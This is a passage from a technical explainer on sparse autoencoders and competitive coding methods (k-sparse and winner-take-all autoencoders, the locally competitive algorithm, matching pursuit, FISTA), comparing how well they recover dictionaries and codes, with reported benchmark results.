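In a small dictionary, a wrong active set can also give zero error. In the earlier example, two different pairs of dictionary vectors can reproduce the input $(2,1)$ exactly. If the input came from $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, those vectors score 2 and 1, but the diagonal vector scores about 2.12, so the winners are the diagonal vector and $(1,0)$. After an exact inversion, these two winners leave no error for more rounds of ITI to correct, so the wrong choice would remain.

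Under stronger assumptions, two networks must learn the same dictionary, apart from the order and scaling of its vectors. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) derives this result using an older theorem on sparse coding. The result requires suitable data, and both networks must reach zero error. Each encoder must also return the original code for any input built from $k$ dictionary vectors. No two such codes can then produce the same input, because the encoder would have to return both.

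The difficulty is the requirement for suitable data. The theorem guarantees that some set of $k\binom{d}{k}^2$ examples is sufficient for $d$ units, which is 940,800 examples for 16 units with $k = 3$ and around $10^{101}$ for 1,000 units with $k = 25$. Its conclusion is also limited to the uniqueness of sparse codes. Uniqueness is a weaker property than low coherence, and it does not ensure that a one-pass ranking finds the codes.

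Results in practice can again be better than the theorem guarantees. Song and colleagues trained autoencoders on 50,000 examples made from 16 known features in 8 dimensions, with three active at a time. The keep-the-largest rule reached an average similarity of 0.97 between learned and true dictionary vectors, compared with 0.63 for a standard sparse autoencoder. They gave the keep-the-largest autoencoder the correct number of units and the correct $k$, much as Földiák had matched his network to the bars.

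With a wrong $k$, an autoencoder can reconstruct its input better while recovering fewer of the true features. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* reports a synthetic test in which raising $k$ from 4 to 13 cut the reconstruction error by a factor of more than 30, while the share of well-represented true features that appeared in the dictionary fell from 100% to 11%. Even when $k$ is right on average, the autoencoder can miss rare features. Korznikov and colleagues repeated their experiment with some features common and most of them rare, as one would expect in real data. The keep-the-largest autoencoder explained 71% of the variance but found only 43% of the features, almost all of them common ones. A falling error is therefore weak evidence that the autoencoder chose the right winners, so it matters how else Makhzani and Frey judged their features.

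### Results on digits and toys

They judged them mainly by classification. They trained the autoencoder without labels, used its codes as the input to a classifier and counted the mistakes on test images. With 1,000 units on MNIST, the results were:

| Method | Test error |
|---|---|
| k-sparse, $k = 40$ | 1.54% |
| k-sparse, $k = 25$ | 1.35% |
| k-sparse, $k = 10$ | 2.10% |
| Best autoencoder with dropout and denoising | 1.60% |

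Dropout switches off random hidden units during training, and denoising corrupts the input and trains the network to restore it. MNIST has 10,000 test digits, so the lead is 25 digits at $k = 25$ and six at $k = 40$. On NORB, a set of photographs of toys under different lighting and from different angles, the error was 8.6% with $k = 150$, against 9.5% for the best alternative. This was a good result for such a simple method in 2013, and it supported the claim that sparsity alone was useful. It is much less clear whether it is evidence about true active sets. Of the three values of $k$ on MNIST, only $k = 10$ leaves a comfortable margin for the condition in Theorem 3.1, and it gave the worst classifier.

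Pictures of the dictionary vectors suggest why. With many winners, the units learned small local strokes, because a digit could be assembled from a lot of little pieces. As Makhzani and Frey lowered $k$, each unit had to account for more of the image, and the patterns grew. At $k = 10$ many of them looked like whole digits. In their view the most local features are too primitive for a simple classifier to combine, while the most global ones no longer split a digit into parts that other digits could share. The middle setting gave the best score. The images were the same throughout, so the size of the "parts" came from the choice of $k$, much as the number of units had decided how Rumelhart and Zipser's network divided its letter pairs. (To keep units from dying at small $k$, the researchers started training with a larger $k$ and lowered it gradually.)

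The codes given to the classifier were also less sparse than those used in training. At test time the encoder kept $\alpha k$ units instead of $k$, with $\alpha = 3$ on MNIST, so the network trained with $k = 25$ kept 75. Makhzani and Frey did this because it improved classification. One plausible reason is that keeping more units makes it more likely that correct ones ranked just below the top $k$ are included, although it also lets in more wrong ones. Gao and colleagues later found a similar effect on reconstruction, where keeping slightly more units than in training reduced the error but keeping many more made it substantially worse.

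The k-sparse autoencoder did not outperform dropout in every set-up. When Makhzani and Frey stacked several layers and then fine-tuned the whole network with labels, the deep k-sparse autoencoder had an error of 0.97% on MNIST, compared with 0.85% for a deep dropout autoencoder.

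## What changes when units compete across examples or image positions?

In the k-sparse autoencoder, units compete with one another for each image. In *Winner-Take-All Autoencoders* (NeurIPS 2015), Makhzani and Frey instead made the images compete for each unit. They also built a convolutional version in which positions within an image compete as well.

### Ranking the inputs for each unit

The network trains on mini-batches, small groups of inputs processed together. In the fully connected version, an encoder with one or more ReLU layers computes every unit's activity for every image in the batch. For each unit, the network keeps the largest $k$ percent of its activities across the batch and sets the rest to zero. The linear decoder reconstructs each image from the remaining activities, and training propagates the error back only through them. With 100 images and $k = 5$, every unit stays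 active for five images. Makhzani and Frey treat the batch as a sample of the whole dataset, so the rule approximates giving each unit a fixed threshold that its activity would exceed for only $k$ percent of all images.

A small example shows what depends on the direction of the ranking. Suppose four inputs give four units these scores, and only four of the 16 may survive:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
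|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 9 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Input 2 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Input 3 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

A k-sparse autoencoder with $k = 1$ keeps one winner per input. If unit 1 wins inputs 1, 2 and 3, and unit 2 wins input 4, every input has a code, but units 3 and 4 go unused and learn nothing.

The lifetime rule keeps one winning input per unit. Input 1 scores highest on units 1 and 2, and input 4 scores highest on units 3 and 4. All four units now learn, which is why Makhzani and Frey presented the rule as a cure for dead units. But no units are active for inputs 2 and 3, so the decoder reconstructs both as its constant offset, and neither input affects the dictionary vectors in this step.

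Ranking scores across the whole batch, the idea behind the later method BatchTopK, keeps 9, 8, 8 and 7. Input 1 then has two active units, inputs 2 and 3 have one each, and input 4 has none. Units 3 and 4 are again unused.

The lifetime rule therefore does not guarantee a sparse code for each input, a flaw Makhzani and Frey had criticised in the KL penalty. In their largest single-layer experiment on MNIST, with 2,000 units and $k = 5$, an average image had 100 active units, but the number could vary between images. An image with no active units is much less likely with 2,000 units than with four, and the reconstruction error penalises very uneven codes.

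An input's code also depends on the rest of its batch. If input 1 were missing from the example, unit 1 would stay active for input 3 and unit 2 for input 2, so both inputs would have a code after all. This makes it awkward to encode a single new image.

### Why convolutional autoencoders copied pixels

A fully connected autoencoder also wastes units on large images. When Makhzani and Frey trained one on photographs of faces, it used separate units for the same mouth, nose or pair of glasses at different positions. Cutting the images into patches of 11 by 11 pixels did not solve the problem, since the network still learned the same horizontal edge at several heights.

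A convolutional autoencoder needs only one filter for each pattern because it applies the same filter at every image position. It records the responses in a grid called a feature map, which shows where the pattern occurs.

But this design makes copying very easy. Each feature map is as large as the image, so a network with 16 maps has 16 times as many hidden units as pixels. If a filter has a single non-zero weight at its centre, its feature map is a copy of the image, and an equally simple decoder filter can reconstruct the image perfectly from that one map. This happened in the experiment on house numbers described earlier, where the spare copies made dropout ineffective. With half of the hidden units removed at random, the chance of losing all 16 copies of a pixel is only 1 in 65,536.

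Denoising, which Makhzani and Frey also used, should be a greater obstacle to copying. A single-pixel filter cannot restore a missing pixel, whereas a wider filter could estimate it from its neighbours. They do not explain why the network still learned to copy. One likely reason is that four in five pixels were intact, so copying already removed most of the error.

An earlier paper, *Stacked Convolutional Auto-Encoders for Hierarchical Feature Extraction* (2011), avoided useless filters differently, by using a max-pooling layer, which keeps only the largest response in each small region of a feature map. It reports that this layer was essential for learning features like those that earlier methods had found.

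### One winning position per feature map

Makhzani and Frey used a much stricter version of this spatial competition. For each image, their network keeps the largest activity in each feature map and sets the others to zero. On an MNIST image of 28 by 28 pixels, it keeps one of the 784 activities in each map, so a network with 128 maps reconstructs the image from at most 128 activities instead of about 100,000.

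The network can no longer just copy its input, because a single-pixel filter with one active position can restore only one pixel. To reduce the error, a filter has to account for as much of the image as possible from one position. The decoder's filters are therefore fairly large, typically 11 by 11 pixels, and each surviving activity can reconstruct a whole stroke or corner. The encoder usually has several layers of smaller filters.

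When a conference reviewer asked why the rule was so strict, Makhzani and Frey replied that they had tried keeping several positions per map. This lowered the reconstruction error but raised the classification error, because the filters became less sharp.

The spatial rule still makes every filter contribute to every image. To allow for rarer patterns, Makhzani and Frey added a lifetime limit as an optional further step. After the spatial competition, each filter has one winning activity per image, or 100 in a batch of 100 images, and the network keeps only the largest $k$ percent of these. They compared three settings on MNIST with 64 filters:

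- With the spatial rule alone, all 64 filters took part in every image, and they learned small local patterns.
- With a lifetime limit of 20%, an average of about 13 filters took part in each image. The filters became more specific, and classification improved.
- With a limit of 5%, the average was about three filters, which had become too specialised to split a digit into reusable parts.

The digits were the same each time, so the limit determined how large a "part" was, as $k$ had in the k-sparse autoencoder. On photograph patches, a 10% limit produced a varied dictionary that included detectors for corners, circles and blobs.

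Neither limit makes the filters compete with one another. Two filters with the same pattern can win at the same position in the same image, and only the shared reconstruction error discourages this duplication. In *AHA! an 'Artificial Hippocampal Algorithm' for Episodic Machine Learning*, Kowadlo, Ahmed and Rawlinson (2019) ranked responses both across filters and across images. They kept only the filters with the largest responses active at each position, and used a lifetime rule to ensure that every filter trained on at least one image per batch. On handwritten characters from many alphabets, the filters learned straight and curved edges, some with junctions.

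### A denser code for the classifier

Makhzani and Frey used these limits only in training. At test time they kept every positive activation, so in the four-by-four example, 14 of the 16 scores would remain instead of four.

For the convolutional network with 128 maps on MNIST, they also applied max-pooling to the unrestricted maps, which gave the classifier 12,800 numbers per image. During training, the decoder had received at most 128 non-zero activities per image. The k-sparse autoencoder had kept three times as many units at test time as in training, but here only the ReLU limited how many units were active at test time.

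They did this because a softer constraint at test time gave better classification, as other researchers had found with related methods. This result and their reply to the reviewer suggest that strict competition was useful for shaping the filters, but that the strictly sparse code was less useful to a classifier. The accuracy figures therefore measure how much class information the whole set of filters provides, not whether the few winners in training correctly described an image.

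### Where competition won and lost

Makhzani and Frey again judged the features mainly by training a classifier on the codes, this time a linear one. The table gives error rates for MNIST and accuracy for Street View House Numbers (SVHN) and CIFAR-10. "Stacked" means that they trained one or more further autoencoders on the output of the first.

| Experiment | Winner-take-all | Alternative | Other differences |
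|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST error, fully connected | 1.20%; stacked 1.11% | k-sparse, 1.35% | 2,000 units in the single-layer network against 1,000 |
| MNIST error, convolutional, 16 maps | 1.02% | Deconvolutional network, 1.38% | Same decoder design, different encoding |
| MNIST error, 300 labels | 3.47% | Supervised network, 7.18% | Winner-take-all also used the unlabelled images |
| SVHN accuracy | 88.5%; stacked 93.1% | Convolutional k-means, 90.6% | The stacked network had a second stage |
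| CIFAR-10 accuracy, 64 maps | 68.9% | k-means, 62.3% | Several encoder layers against one |
| CIFAR-10 accuracy, 256 maps | 72.3% | k-means, 70.2% | Several encoder layers against one |
| CIFAR-10 accuracy, best network | 80.1% | Deep k-means, 82.0%; matching pursuit, 82.9% | Both alternatives had more maps in their first two stages |

The fully connected network misclassified only 15 fewer test digits than the k-sparse autoencoder and had twice as many units, so the result is weak evidence that ranking inputs works better than ranking units. Makhzani and Frey attribute the improvement to the larger networks that the lifetime rule let them train. They ran a cleaner test on a restricted Boltzmann machine, a probabilistic network with one hidden layer, where adding the lifetime rule cut the MNIST error from 1.60% to 1.38%.

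The best-matched convolutional comparison, from the reply to the reviewers, is between a winner-take-all network and a deconvolutional network with 16 maps each and the same decoder design. The deconvolutional network also reconstructs images from sparse feature maps, but it has no encoder and must search for each image's code. The winner-take-all network made about a quarter fewer errors.

The stacked convolutional network, with 128 maps in its first stage and 2,048 in its second, had an error of 0.48% on MNIST, compared with 0.84% for the best deconvolutional network. A scattering network, whose filters are fixed in advance instead of learned, did better at 0.43%, as did a convolutional kernel network at 0.39%.

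With 300 labels, the stacked network made about half as many errors as the supervised one, but it had also learned its filters from all 60,000 training images, while the supervised network had seen only the 300. The result therefore shows the value of unlabelled images more than the value of competition. The two unsupervised alternatives are a fairer comparison, and the stacked network's lead over them was smaller. Its error rate was 3.47%, against 4.15% for the kernel network and 4.70% for the scattering network. The scattering network did better than the stacked network at 2,000 labels, and the supervised network did better at 10,000. In their reply to the reviewers, Makhzani and Frey added that with many labels, fine-tuning the whole network from the learned filters was only marginally better than training it from random weights.

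On SVHN, the single-stage network scored about two percentage points below k-means. Adding a second stage raised accuracy by 4.6 points and put the network ahead, so depth explains the better result at least as well as the selection rule does. With only 1,000 labels, the stacked network reached 76.2% accuracy, compared with 63.9% for a deep variational autoencoder, which was also unsupervised but not convolutional.

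K-means is also a form of competition, as Rumelhart and Zipser's rule showed, because it assigns each image patch to one winner. The k-means rows therefore compare two kinds of competition, and on CIFAR-10 the winner-take-all network beat k-means by 6.6 points with 64 maps but by only 2.1 with 256. Makhzani and Frey credit the advantage to convolution, which saves the network from learning shifted copies of the same pattern. The deeper encoder may also have contributed to the gain on CIFAR-10. Even their "shallow" networks had several encoder layers, and on SVHN they found that replacing one layer of large filters with a stack of layers with small filters significantly improved accuracy.

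K-means could also make up the difference with more maps. With 4,000 maps in a single layer, it reached 79.6% on CIFAR-10, above the two-stage winner-take-all network (77.9%) and close to the best three-stage one (80.1%). The three-stage network had 256, 1,024 and 4,096 maps. Deep k-means had 1,600, 3,200 and 3,200, and the method based on matching pursuit had 3,200, 6,400 and 6,400 and averaged the predictions of seven models. Neither the winner-take-all network's losses here nor its win on SVHN shows whether the winner-take-all rule itself was better or worse.

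### Competition inside small blocks

The most accurate network in Makhzani and Frey's SVHN and CIFAR-10 tables, at 97.5% and 88.3%, was maxout, a supervised network that also relied on competition. *Maxout Networks* (Goodfellow, Warde-Farley and colleagues, 2013) introduced the design, in which linear units form small groups and each group outputs its largest score. A group with scores of 0.5 and 0.8 outputs 0.8. The next layer applies the same weight to this number whichever unit produced it, and does not receive the winner's identity. Goodfellow and colleagues describe the representation as "not sparse at all", although each training step changes only the winner's weights in each group.

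*Compete to Compute*, published the same year by Srivastava, Masci and colleagues, also divided each layer into small blocks, but in its local winner-take-all method each unit kept its own output, so the output shows which unit won. If the two units in a block score 0.5 and 0.8, the block outputs 0 and 0.8. With blocks of two, half of the units are normally active for every input, a much looser limit than in the winner-take-all autoencoder. This selection is the only non-linear operation in these layers, as in the k-sparse autoencoder, but the whole network learns from labels.

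On MNIST, their network had an error of 1.28%, compared with 1.43% for ReLU units and 1.30% for ReLU units with dropout. It also lost less accuracy on old digits after training on new ones. They trained networks on the digits 0 to 4, then on 5 to 9 with a new output layer, then restored the old output layer and retested the first five digits. Error rose from about 1.6% to 6.1% with local winner-take-all, from 1.3% to 16.6% with ReLU units, and from 1.4% to 57.8% with sigmoid units. The 6.1% and 16.6% figures varied a lot between runs.

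Srivastava and colleagues explain this by treating the network as a large collection of overlapping subnetworks. Each input activates one subset of units, and training on that input changes only that subset. If different digits activate different subsets, learning one digit barely disrupts what the network has learned about another. Consistent with this, the subsets for 3 and 8 shared more units than those for 1 and 2, and the overlap shrank during training for every pair of digits.

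In *Understanding Locally Competitive Networks* (2014), Srivastava, Masci and colleagues tested how much information the choice of active units carries. They recorded which units in the last hidden layer were active, but not how strongly, and classified each test image by the training images with the most similar subsets of active units. On MNIST, this method made 154 mistakes in 10,000 for a local winner-take-all network, compared with 142 for the network's own output. For a maxout network, where they recorded which unit won each group, the method made 131 mistakes, compared with 116 for the network's output. The loss was greater on harder data such as CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, where using only the subsets raised the error from 34.5% to 43.6%.

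*Nonparametric Bayesian Deep Networks with Local Competition* (2018) reports that a later, probabilistic version of the same idea also produced different winners for different digits. In a layer with blocks of two units, the most frequent winners for any two digits matched in fewer than half of the blocks. This is close to the minimum, because with ten digits and two units per block, two digits must match in at least 44% of blocks, averaged over all pairs.

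These experiments show that the set of winners can carry most of the information needed to identify a digit. But the networks learned from labels, so training rewarded them for separating the classes. A set of active units can also identify a digit even if no single unit represents a stroke or another part of it.

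## What can lateral inhibition do that keeping the largest units cannot?

Units in a k-sparse autoencoder compete only through a ranking. Each unit's score depends on the input and the unit's own weights, and the other units affect only whether that score is high enough for the unit to stay active. Lateral inhibition is more direct, because an active unit lowers the activity of other units. Földiák's network learned the strength of this inhibition from how often two units fired together. In sparse coding, the strength is the overlap between the two units' dictionary vectors.

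Keeping the largest units can select the wrong ones when dictionary vectors overlap. For example, with three unit dictionary vectors, $a = (1, 0, 0)$, $b = (0.8, 0, 0.6)$ and $c = (0, 1, 0)$, and the input $x = a + 0.3c = (1, 0.3, 0)$, the scores are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.3, so keeping the two largest selects $a$ and $b$. This is the same mistake as in the earlier example of iterative thresholding, since $b$ scores well only because it has an overlap of 0.8 with $a$. The reconstruction $a + 0.8b = (1.64, 0, 0.48)$ overshoots the first coordinate by 64% and misses the second completely. Its squared error is 0.73, while the correct pair, $a$ and $c$, could reach zero.

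Keeping the $k$ largest units does not include explaining away, where one active unit suppresses another that responds to the same part of the input. Suppose unit $a$ overlaps strongly with unit $b$ and not at all with unit $c$. Once $a$ is active, it accounts for everything in the input that $b$ responded to, so $b$ should be inactive. But in a ranking, a high score for $a$ only takes up one of the $k$ places, which has the same effect on $b$ as on $c$.

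### The locally competitive algorithm

Christopher Rozell and colleagues published a network with this kind of inhibition in 2008, the locally competitive algorithm (LCA). Each unit has an internal state $u_i$ that changes over time and an output $z_i$ that stays at zero until the state passes a threshold $\lambda$. In the version with non-negative outputs, the equations are

$$\tau \frac{du_i}{dt} = w_i \cdot x - u_i - \sum_{j \ne i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, z_j, \qquad z_i = \max(u_i - \lambda,\, 0).$$

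The first term is the unit's ordinary score, which pushes the state up. The second makes the state decay, with a time constant $\tau$. The sum is the inhibition. Each active unit $j$ reduces the state of unit $i$ by its own output times the inner product of their dictionary vectors, so units with perpendicular vectors do not affect each other. (If the inner product is negative, the effect is a boost.)

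With this soft threshold, which also subtracts $\lambda$ from every output, the network minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|x - Wz\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|.$$

This is the L1-penalised objective of sparse coding, with a factor of one half that makes the shrinkage $\lambda$ instead of $\lambda/2$. The right-hand side of the state equation equals $w_i \cdot (x - Wz) + z_i - u_i$. For an active unit, $u_i - z_i = \lambda$, so the state changes at the rate $w_i \cdot (x - Wz) - \lambda$, which is the negative of the objective's slope with respect to $z_i$. The network comes to rest when it meets the conditions for a minimum: every active unit's dictionary vector has an inner product of exactly $\lambda$ with the remaining error, and no silent unit's vector has a larger one. *Convergence and Rate Analysis of Neural Networks for Sparse Approximation* (Balavoine, Romberg and Rozell, 2011) later supplied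 the convergence analysis that the method had lacked.

In the example, with $\lambda = 0.1$ and all states starting at zero, units $a$ and $b$ first rise together. After about 1.4 time constants, their outputs are roughly 0.53 and 0.28. As the output of $a$ grows, it inhibits $b$ more, and after about 11 time constants $b$ drops below the threshold. At rest, the states are 1.0 for $a$, $0.8 - 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.08$ for $b$ and 0.3 for $c$, and the outputs are 0.9, 0 and 0.2. The active set is correct, but the outputs of $a$ and $c$ are each 0.1 too low because of the L1 penalty. Any threshold below 0.3 would give the same active set, because the state of $b$ always settles at 0.8 times the threshold.

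When the network is at rest, its states equal $z + W^\top(x - Wz)$. Iterative thresholding with inversion ranks this quantity in every round. The k-sparse autoencoder runs only the first round, when $z$ is still zero and no unit has inhibited any other.

### Matching pursuit

Matching pursuit also finds the right active set, but it chooses units one at a time. It scores every dictionary vector against the input, picks the one with the highest score, and uses that score as the unit's value. It then subtracts that unit's contribution from the input and repeats the process on the remainder.

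In the example, it first takes $a$ with a value of 1.0, which leaves $(0, 0.3, 0)$. The new scores are 0, 0 and 0.3, so it takes $c$ with a value of 0.3, and nothing is left. The subtraction acts as inhibition, because removing $z_a a$ from the input lowers the score of $b$ by $(a \cdot b)\, z_a$, the same product that appears in the LCA.

The LCA adjusts all its values together, whereas matching pursuit never revises a value after setting it. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, point out that matching pursuit therefore inflates the first value whenever two overlapping vectors are both present. For the input $a + 0.5b$, it gives $a$ a value of 1.4, which includes part of $b$. Subtracting $1.4a$ then leaves $b$ with a value of only 0.18. The LCA with a threshold of 0.1 settles at about 0.94 for $a$ and 0.44 for $b$, much closer to the true 1 and 0.5.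 Orthogonal matching pursuit recovers the true values exactly because it refits all the chosen values after each step.

Matching pursuit also can't undo a wrong first choice. In the earlier example with the input $(2, 1)$, it selects the diagonal vector first, although the input came from $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. The LCA doesn't find the true pair either. With a small threshold, it settles on the diagonal and $(1, 0)$, because their values add up to about 2.41, while those of the true pair add up to 3. Explaining away removes units that the others make redundant, but when two sets of units both fit the input, the LCA favors the set with the lower penalty, which may not be the set that produced the input.

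### What an encoder can correct in one pass

The three-vector example used tied weights, as the k-sparse autoencoder does, which put the one-pass encoder at an unnecessary disadvantage. Many later SAEs learn separate encoder weights. If the encoder weights for the three units are $(1, 0, -\tfrac{4}{3})$, $(0, 0, \tfrac{5}{3})$ and $(0, 1, 0)$, the scores for the same input are 1, 0 and 0.3, and the ranking picks the right units. Each of these weight vectors is perpendicular to the other two units' dictionary vectors, so the encoder cancels the overlap between $a$ and $b$ before the ranking, for every input.

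Complete cancellation is possible because there are only three dictionary vectors in three dimensions. With $N$ units and fewer dimensions, $M$, the table of every unit's score on every dictionary vector has rank at most $M$, because every score comes from an $M$-dimensional input. Complete cancellation would require a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which has rank $N$. If the diagonal entries are all 1, an argument like the one behind the Welch bound shows that the root-mean-square of the other entries cannot fall below that bound, whatever the encoder weights are. Training can move the interference to pairs of features that rarely occur together, and thresholds can remove small amounts of it, but fixed weights cannot cancel all of it.

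*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) uses the same limit on rank to prove that a one-pass encoder falls short of optimal sparse inference, a shortfall it calls the amortisation gap. The theorem assumes that any two features can occur together and that there are enough dimensions for an ideal method to recover every sparse code.

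A one-pass ReLU encoder cannot recover every code. To do so, when only feature 1 is present, unit 1's score would have to equal that feature's strength, and the other units would have to score zero or less. Unit 1's score would also have to stay the same when feature 2 is added. Scores before the ReLU are linear, so unit 1's score on the pair is the sum of its scores on the two features alone, and feature 2 must therefore contribute exactly zero to unit 1. The same holds for every other pair, so all off-diagonal entries must be zero, which is impossible for a table of rank $M$. A similar argument applies to keeping the largest scores if the features can have any strength, because that rule leaves the winners' scores unchanged.

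The proof shows that some codes are wrong, but not how many or by how much. O'Neill and colleagues explain that it is therefore compatible with the guarantees in *Sparse Coding and Autoencoders*, which hold only with high probability. The theorem also doesn't apply to networks that have several layers or refine their codes repeatedly.

### Do better codes lead to better dictionaries?

To measure the gap, O'Neill and colleagues generated 8-dimensional inputs from 16 known features, with three active at a time. They paired each unit with a true feature and averaged the correlations between the paired activities, so a perfect code scores 1. They compared a standard SAE with three alternatives: a multilayer encoder, whose hidden layer lets it compute interactions that a single layer cannot; sparse coding, which optimises each code separately; and a hybrid that optimises each code using the SAE's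 trained dictionary.

The widest multilayer encoder scored about 0.1 higher than the single-layer one when both were trained directly on the true codes. The difference was slightly larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions. When the true dictionary was supplied instead, the multilayer encoder led by nearly 10%, and optimising each code separately did best.

The results changed when the methods had to learn the codes and the dictionary together. Sparse coding scored over 10% higher than the other methods on the codes, and its dictionary was about 10% better than the SAE's. But the hybrid scored about the same as the SAE, so better inference no longer helped once the SAE had learned its dictionary. Sparse coding's advantage shrank when some features were much more common than others. O'Neill and colleagues did not test autoencoders that keep the $k$ largest units, which they left for future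 work.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues did include them, and also tested how well each method handles new combinations of known features. They gave each active feature a strength between 0 and 1 and mixed the features into fewer dimensions. The task was to tell whether feature 1's strength was above 0.5. In training, feature 1 occurred only with partners from the first half of the feature list, and in the test only with partners from the second half. An encoder can do well in training by relying on the usual partners, but it fails when they change. For the optimisation, they used FISTA, a fast algorithm that minimises the same objective as the LCA and computes each code from only the input and the dictionary.

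With the true dictionary, a classifier using FISTA's codes was right on about 97% of the new combinations, whether there were 50 features or 10,000, so overlap between features did not make the problem unsolvable. With a dictionary learned by alternating between FISTA and dictionary updates, accuracy was 92% for up to 500 features, the range in which the learning succeeded. A supervised linear classifier on the mixed inputs reached 83%. At 10,000 features, the learned dictionary was poor, and its codes had a correlation of only about 0.3 with the true ones.

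Barin-Pacela and colleagues then kept the dictionaries of trained SAEs and replaced their encoders with FISTA. This made little difference for most types of SAE. The correlation with the true codes stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4, compared with 0.75 to 0.95 for the dictionary learned with FISTA. They conclude that the bottleneck is the dictionary rather than inference.

Their results for the keep-the-largest autoencoder are less clear-cut. With 100 features and ten active at a time, its dictionary vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, but only 49% of its winners were correct. FISTA reached a correlation of 0.87 using this dictionary, while the autoencoder's own codes levelled off at around 0.35 to 0.45 in a test of the same size. So in this case the dictionary was good, but the autoencoder ranked the features poorly. The rough calculation for Korznikov and colleagues'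 experiment suggested the same.

The dictionary became the bottleneck with 5,000 features. Only 3% of the units the keep-the-largest autoencoder selected were correct, and the SAEs' dictionary vectors had a similarity of 0.2 to 0.35 with the true ones. A dictionary learned with FISTA was no closer, with a similarity of about 0.25.

The conclusion is also weaker for the ReLU autoencoder and for JumpReLU, a variant in which each unit outputs zero unless its activity exceeds a minimum. In these experiments, both activated about 90% of their units when only 10% of the features were present. The comparison therefore does not show how properly tuned, sparser versions would perform.

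Barin-Pacela and colleagues also trained dictionaries of 16,384 units on the internal activity of Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google. On eight text-classification tasks, classifiers using the FISTA codes averaged 95.8%, against 94.6% for the keep-the-largest autoencoder and 95.6% for the model's raw activity. FISTA beat the autoencoder on all eight tasks, but its average lead over the raw activity was only 0.2 points, and none of the tasks involved new combinations of features.

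### Matching pursuit as an encoder

If the dictionary is often the problem, one remedy is to learn it with stronger inference. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) built MP-SAE, an autoencoder whose encoder is matching pursuit. Each step picks one unit and subtracts its contribution from what remains of the input, and training backpropagates the error through all the steps. The network uses the same dictionary to score units and to reconstruct the input, so it has about half as many weights as an SAE with a separate encoder.

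The remainder after each step is perpendicular to the vector just used, so the squared error falls by the square of the value assigned. In the three-vector example, the error goes from 1.09 to 0.09 and then to 0. An extra step therefore never increases the error, so users can choose the number of active units after training. Costa and colleagues confirmed this on the activity of DINOv2, a vision model. Keep-the-largest autoencoders often reconstructed worse when $k$ was much larger than in training, as Gao and colleagues had seen on language models.

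On MNIST, MP-SAE reconstructed digits better than four one-pass autoencoders at every sparsity level tested. With ten active units, its error kept falling as the dictionary grew, while theirs levelled off. The most frequently used vectors in its 1,000-unit dictionary looked like pen strokes, but those with the highest average activity looked like whole, idealised digits. MP-SAE tended to select the whole-digit vectors first and add strokes later. Two vectors were enough to reproduce the overall shape of a zero with a stroke through it.

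MP-SAE's dictionary also had more overlap than those of the one-pass autoencoders. Costa and colleagues measured this with the Babel function, which finds the largest total overlap that any one vector has with a group of $r$ others. But the vectors that MP-SAE used together for a single image overlapped less than those the other autoencoders used together. Explaining away should produce this pattern, because a dictionary can contain several similar versions of a 7 if using one removes the reason to use the rest. A one-pass encoder tends to activate similar vectors together, so Costa and colleagues argue that its training favours nearly perpendicular vectors.

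This hierarchy, from whole shapes to strokes, may come from the method as much as from the digits. Matching pursuit always starts with the vector that removes the most error, so training favors vectors that cover a large part of the image.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), by the same group, includes a test on features with a known hierarchy. The group made 20 features, 11 of them parents, and gave three of the parents three children each. Children of the same parent overlapped, but features on different levels were perpendicular. The researchers measured how well each autoencoder reproduced both properties.

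When siblings overlapped only slightly, the ReLU and BatchTopK autoencoders preserved that overlap but mixed the parent's direction into the children's vectors, an error known as feature absorption. A Matryoshka autoencoder, which has to reconstruct the input from smaller parts of its dictionary as well as from the whole, kept the levels apart but gave siblings a false negative overlap. Only MP-SAE got both right, and it still did at moderate overlap. At high overlap it became less accurate on both, and eventually it kept the levels apart but lost the correct overlap between siblings.

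*From Flat to Hierarchical* credits the subtraction step for this success, but the learned dictionary also matters. Matching pursuit would pick a merged parent-and-child vector if the dictionary contained one, because that vector describes the combination with one unit instead of two. The test also suits the method, because features on different levels are perpendicular, so subtracting a parent leaves its child untouched. The paper warns that MP-SAE may fit flat or entangled features poorly, and presents it as a tool for a particular kind of structure rather than a better SAE in general.

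The researchers also tested real activity from CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in a shared space. Most units in ordinary SAEs responded only to images or only to text, whereas many MP-SAE units responded to both. The researchers interpret this as the recovery of shared concepts. That is plausible, but nobody knows CLIP's true features, so this test can't confirm it as the synthetic test could.

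### What the extra steps require

A one-pass encoder multiplies the input by its weights once. Each step of an iterative method such as FISTA needs two multiplications of that size, one to rebuild the input from the current code and one to score the remaining error. A hundred steps therefore take about 200 times as much computation as one pass. Barin-Pacela and colleagues report that FISTA typically takes 100 to 300 steps. LISTA, a trained variant with separate weights for each step, reaches similar solutions in 10 to 20.

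Matching pursuit needs one step for each active unit. With 32 active units, rescoring the whole dictionary at each step takes about as much computation as running a one-pass encoder 32 times. Storing the overlaps between all pairs of units in a table makes each update much faster, but for 16,384 units the table has 268 million entries. The steps must also run one after another, which makes poor use of graphics processors.

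In Barin-Pacela and colleagues' synthetic tests with up to 1,000 features, learning a dictionary with FISTA took about as long as training an SAE, but FISTA took up to 6,000 seconds to learn the largest dictionaries.

### Better inference without more readable units

People who use SAEs to study language models also want units they can understand. O'Neill and colleagues compared three encoders on this, using the activity of GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. They trained each on 406 million tokens (words or pieces of words), with 16,896 units for 768 dimensions. GPT-4o, a later model, then described 500 randomly chosen units from each encoder, based on the tokens that activated each unit most strongly. A second copy of GPT-4o used each description to predict which new examples would activate the unit. False alarms and misses both lower the F1 score of these predictions, which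 is 1 if they are perfect.

| Encoder | Reconstruction error | Active units per token | Dead units | Median F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-pass SAE | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | about 0.6 |
| Multilayer encoder | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
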